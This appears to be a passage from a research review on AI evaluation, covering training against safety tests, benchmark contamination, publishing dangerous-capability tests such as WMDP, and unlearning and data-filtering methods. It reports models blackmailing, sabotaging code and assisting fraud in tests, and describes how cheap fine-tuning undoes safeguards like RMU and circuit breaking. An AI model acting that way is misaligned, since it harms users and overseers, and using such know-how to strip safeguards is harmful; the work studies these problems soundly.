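Besides being less like the tests, the advice data had answers that Claude had rewritten to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, training on advice data left the misbehavior rate at 19%, hardly better than no training. So using data unlike the test is not enough by itself, and some of the advice data's advantage on the wider audit may come from more careful answers. A fairer comparison would use scenario data with answers rewritten in the same way.

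Other kinds of broad training carried over too. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of these texts resembled the test. Earlier training can also affect how later training generalizes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different values, then gave both identical fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values.

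Narrow learning does more harm on safety tests than on chemistry tests, where an inflated score may disappoint a customer. Once a model has learned to pass a safety test, developers can no longer rely on that test to detect unsafe behavior, so Kutasov and colleagues call direct training on such tests risky. New scenarios can restore some of the ability to detect it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes four further kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

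### Remedies and their costs

Using separate questions for profiling and for the reported score makes that score less precise. If a developer splits 1,000 questions in half, the standard error of a score near 50% rises from 1.6 to 2.2 points. Articles often omit such margins. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Splitting the questions protects against lucky scores and memorization of the profiling set. But the two halves share their topics and format, so narrow learning and format practice raise the score on both. The protection also weakens if the developer repeatedly uses the second half to choose between versions of the model.

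New questions offer more protection against contamination. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, recommends benchmarks that add questions every month and programs that generate questions during the test. However, hiring experts to write questions is expensive, and a program may produce variations on a few templates, which a model can be trained on.

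New questions may also differ in difficulty. If they are 5 points harder than the old ones, a model that has never seen either set will look contaminated. An auditor can check this with models trained before the original questions became public. If those models also score 5 points lower on the new questions, the difference is due to difficulty.

Private tests keep the questions off the web. OpenAI gives the example of GDPval, for which professionals write tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI admits that this takes a lot of resources. Secrecy also makes mistakes in the test harder to find. It took several rounds of expert review to uncover the faults in SWE-bench Verified, even though anyone could read its problems. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it lacked the information to reach a verdict on four of them.

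A private test may also become known to the developer. To test a commercial model, an auditor usually has to send the questions to the developer's computers, as Chatbot Arena does. The developer can promise not to keep the questions, but an outsider would find that hard to verify. An auditor could instead run the model on independent computers, if the developer will provide a copy.

Disclosure takes less work than any of these. A developer could list the tests that guided its choice of data and the tests it first looked at after the model was finished, as the Tülu 3 team did. For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues propose publishing every version's score, with no option to withdraw it, and limiting each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time.

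A developer's list of the tests that guided its training can be incomplete even if the developer is honest, because the developer may not know how all of its data was written or filtered. It may have bought examples that a supplier wrote to resemble a benchmark, or used a public collection that someone else filtered with evaluation-aware targeting. The list also doesn't show how many points the targeting added. Readers can make a rough check by comparing the model's lead over its rivals on the listed tests with its lead on other tests, but only if both groups of tests cover similar abilities and the rivals' developers publish their lists too.

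## Maps of dangerous abilities: arguments and removal experiments

Publishing the tests that guided a model's training helps readers judge its scores, but some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Responsible developers use these tests to check whether a model is too dangerous to release, but someone who wants those abilities in a model could use them to find out what it still lacks. Evaluators therefore have to decide how much of these tests to publish. Some researchers also use them to choose what a model should not learn.

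### How a test could spread the ability it measures

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should test their models for dangerous abilities, including cyberattacks and weapons acquisition. The 21 researchers, some from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also listed ways the testing itself could do harm. Results could reveal that a new kind of attack is possible. The paper compares this to the 1940s, when the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was supposedly that it could be built at all. Other people could fine-tune models on the test questions, copy the techniques evaluators use to draw out hidden abilities, or misuse a model that researchers had made dangerous on purpose. A developer that learned from a rival's results that it was falling behind might also cut back on safety to catch up.

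Capability maps add a possibility that this list doesn't state explicitly, which is that a developer could leave the questions out of its training data and use only the scores to find a model's weaknesses. Suppose a published test divides an area of hazardous knowledge into 20 topics, and a model does well on 17 of them. Its developer then knows which three topics to buy data for and can check after each purchase whether the score has risen. The EvalTree and STAT experiments used this kind of information to improve models' mathematics. Shevlane and colleagues argue that the hazards exist but don't measure them.

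### The case for publishing

A capable developer can make its own capability map. AutoBencher finds a topic where models do badly and writes a benchmark on it for about $15, so withholding a test might delay such a developer very little. Finding a gap may also be easier than filling it, because the developer still needs suitable data and people who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. But secrecy does keep outsiders from judging whether a test is any good, for example when a company says that its model failed a private test of weapons knowledge.

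Outsiders can find flaws in a public test, as they did with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, computer security and chemistry. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for guessing. They dropped the biology questions that three models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of about 1,270.

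Li and colleagues published WMDP partly because private tests were holding back research on reducing misuse. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that managing the risks of freely downloadable models requires openness about evaluations as well as the models.

### What evidence could settle

How much risk to accept in exchange for better checking is a question of values, but both sides also rely on factual claims.

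One argument for publishing maps of dangerous abilities is that developers can easily draw their own. This is harder for hazardous subjects than for ordinary ones. WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, cost over $200,000 to build, or about $50 a question, and at least two experts from different organizations checked every question. A language model that writes its own questions is least reliable on the subjects it knows least about. Publishing an expert test could therefore save a small group a lot of money, but a large developer could easily pay for its own.

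Another claim is that data and skill are scarcer than knowledge of the gap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. They add that this assumes a suitable dataset, which may not be available, and that some people lack the skill. If data and skill are the main obstacles, publishing a collection of training text could do more harm than publishing a score.

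The concern about maps also depends on dangerous abilities needing targeted training. If general progress produces an ability, a map makes less difference. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically for cyber tasks and that any skill at them probably reflects general improvement. According to Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found software vulnerabilities in 79.4% of Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz tests, almost as many as the company's Mythos 5 model (80%). But it turned them into working attacks in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Finding flaws apparently needed little targeted training, while exploiting them may need more. The two models also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of targeted training.

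None of these works measures how much sooner a dangerous ability appeared because someone had published a test of it. Researchers could study the effect of publication safely by writing tests on 40 harmless, obscure topics, publishing a random 20, and tracking how much new models improve on each half over two years. The unpublished half is needed because models improve anyway, so comparing scores before and after publication would not be enough. If scores rose by 15 points on the published topics and 12 on the others, the estimated effect of publication would be about 3 points. But if gains varied by about 10 points from topic to topic, the standard error would also be about 3 points, so a convincing study would need several hundred topics. It would also have to separate gains due to developers deliberately targeting the published topics from gains due to leaked test questions.

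### How much to disclose

Evaluators can choose between full publication and secrecy in several ways:

| Choice | What it gives someone who wants the ability | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Questions, a list of topics and a score to raise | The questions, the grading and the scores of any model they can run |
| Publish results without questions | Evidence of what is possible and how far rivals have got | Whether the conclusions fit the reported figures |
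| Share privately with chosen evaluators | Nothing, unless the material leaks | Nothing directly, though the chosen evaluators can check everything |
| Publish a small sample of questions | A few examples of the topics and format | The quality of the sample, but not the overall score |

WMDP's public questions cover knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge or a step towards it, but leave out the most dangerous details. Experts flagged sensitive questions for removal, and two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question. Li and colleagues kept the 122 removed biology questions as a private test. Two models had similar accuracy on the private and public questions, so the public ones seem to be a reasonable substitute for the private ones. This makes the WMDP score more useful for checking safety, but also a better guide for someone trying to raise the hazardous ability.

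Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 names several cyber tests and summarizes the results, including that Mythos 5.1 does much better than Opus 5 on almost all of them. Anthropic refers readers to a redacted risk report for more detail. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers could tell each other less than this before a release, for instance only that a model had passed a high threshold.

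Researchers also differ in how much they release. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code so others could study the effects of filtering. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, published their findings about protein models but withheld the models, data and code.

### WMDP and unlearning

Li and colleagues also used their test to guide the removal of hazardous knowledge. Unlearning is further training that is meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. Their method changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, by minimizing

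total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is small when activations on hazardous text have moved towards those of a "novice" in the subject, and the retain loss is small when activations on ordinary text have stayed close to the original model's. The setting α determines how strongly the method protects ordinary knowledge. A later version, RMU, moves activations on hazardous text in a random direction instead.

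The table shows scores for two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, before and after unlearning. MT-Bench rates conversation out of 10. The other scores are percentages, and guessing would give about 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | After | Yi-34B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP computer security | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
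| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

Zephyr-7B's MMLU average fell only slightly, but the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. It kept most of its knowledge of general biology and computer science. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of useful information.

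A score near 25% shows that the model no longer gives the right answers, but not that the knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues tried to detect the knowledge in the model's activations and did little better than chance. They also searched automatically for prompts that would bring it back and found none, but they tried this on only one question from each subject. They designed RMU mainly for models that a company runs on its own computers, which outsiders can't freely retrain. Later studies tested it on models that people can download, and found that a little further training undid much of its effect.

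The benchmark has also shrunk, from 4,157 questions in the 2024 edition to roughly 3,670 in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which lists about 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in computer security and 408 in chemistry. Scores from the two editions may not be strictly comparable.

### Deep Ignorance: leaving the text out

O'Brien and colleagues filtered a model's pretraining text to try to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge. The filter removes text to lower scores on a benchmark, the reverse of BETR and similar methods, which select text to raise them.

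1. **Search for terms.** A language model drew up a list of terms from 24,453 documents related to WMDP's biology questions. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. This simple search clears more than nine tenths of the documents.
2. **Read the rest.** A small classifier, trained on examples that experts had labeled, estimates whether each remaining document contains hazardous knowledge or only ordinary biology.

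The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The stronger filter skipped the second step and removed every document the search flagged, which was 8.42% of the main pretraining collection. A lighter version used the classifier in the last stage of training, where it removed 4.96% of documents instead of 9.36%. Both steps together took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

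The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and the researchers found no loss of ability outside biology. On multiple-choice questions, filtering lowered the biology score less than circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after training that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text.

The filtered models, however, withstood up to 10,000 steps of training meant to restore the missing knowledge, over ten times as many as models with safeguards added afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles, which a harmless user might do, quickly weakened circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models.

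The WMDP score may overstate how broadly the filter removed hazardous knowledge. The search terms came from papers that Li and colleagues had used to write the biology questions, so the filter may have removed more of the knowledge that WMDP tests than of other hazardous knowledge. A test based on different papers would show how far the effect extends.

The researchers also added false biology texts to the training data, hoping that a misinformed model would be even safer than an ignorant one. But this often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. If so, this is another case in which scores changed without a change in the knowledge they are meant to measure.

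Filtering the training data removes knowledge from a model but not the ability to use information in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking reduced their ability to use such passages, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination resisted every attack tested. The researchers point out that a person who can find such a passage can also read it, so the model may give them little extra help.

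### How long removal lasts

Researchers often study removal using a harmless subject, because small models know too little about weapons for a test to show any change. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a history article with one medical sentence could stay in the training data without that sentence.

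The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering also slightly lowered the score in biology, but not in subjects further from medicine. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

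Removing a subject from a model's training data might make it harder to teach the model to refuse questions about that subject. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model trained on filtered documents did worse and refused many harmless requests.

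In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and, once every 50 training steps, also updated the model to make its predictions of the removed text worse. The table shows results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns show the change in loss compared with an unfiltered model, where higher is worse. The last column shows how many million tokens of further training on medical text a model needed to predict such text as well as the unfiltered one.

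| Method | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 |

RMU raised the loss on the medical questions most, but its effect was almost as easy to undo as that of document filtering alone. Suppression during pretraining lasted about 20 times as long. A map drawn before release therefore can't show how durable a removal is, and a developer who looked only at the medical questions would choose RMU.

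Even the best result, 2.09 million tokens, is only about a hundredth of one percent of the roughly 20 billion tokens used to pretrain the model. Suppression's advantage over filtering grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at a billion. It is unclear whether this trend would continue in leading models, or whether weapons knowledge would behave like medical knowledge.

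Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences instead of text. Removing virus proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting virus proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. As with medicine, the effect was larger in larger models. But further training restored the lost performance, and it cost about $80 or less even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

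The average loss was also a poor guide to individual viruses. One family accounted for about three quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting virus sequences. Performance on a separate task, predicting the effects of mutations, hardly changed for two other families. A developer who relied on the average might think filtering had removed an ability that was still largely intact for some viruses.

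### Abilities that are hard to separate

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and less well for narrow topics or for habits such as producing toxic text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes filtering as more effective for broad domains than for narrower behaviors. Filtering does not always work even on dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that one form of it was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of downloadable models. They suspect that details such as the amount of text removed matter, but developers often don't report them.

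Computer security is an especially difficult case because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber abilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. The quotation doesn't show how well this worked or what other abilities the model lost. Developers differ in which dangers their filters cover. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viruses or virus proteins out of the training data as a safeguard. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and adult content from pretraining text, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

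Developers may be able to give different users access to different abilities. Li and colleagues suggested giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the original. With filtering, developers would have to train a separate model for each level of access. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) instead puts each dual-use ability in its own module, which a developer can switch on only for some users. In its comparison, filtering needed five times as many parameters in total to provide the same five combinations of abilities.

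*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an earlier method that also confines knowledge to one part of a model so that a developer can remove it. The paper tests the method by removing knowledge of Spanish or biology from models with at most 254 million parameters, which are too small for meaningful results on WMDP.
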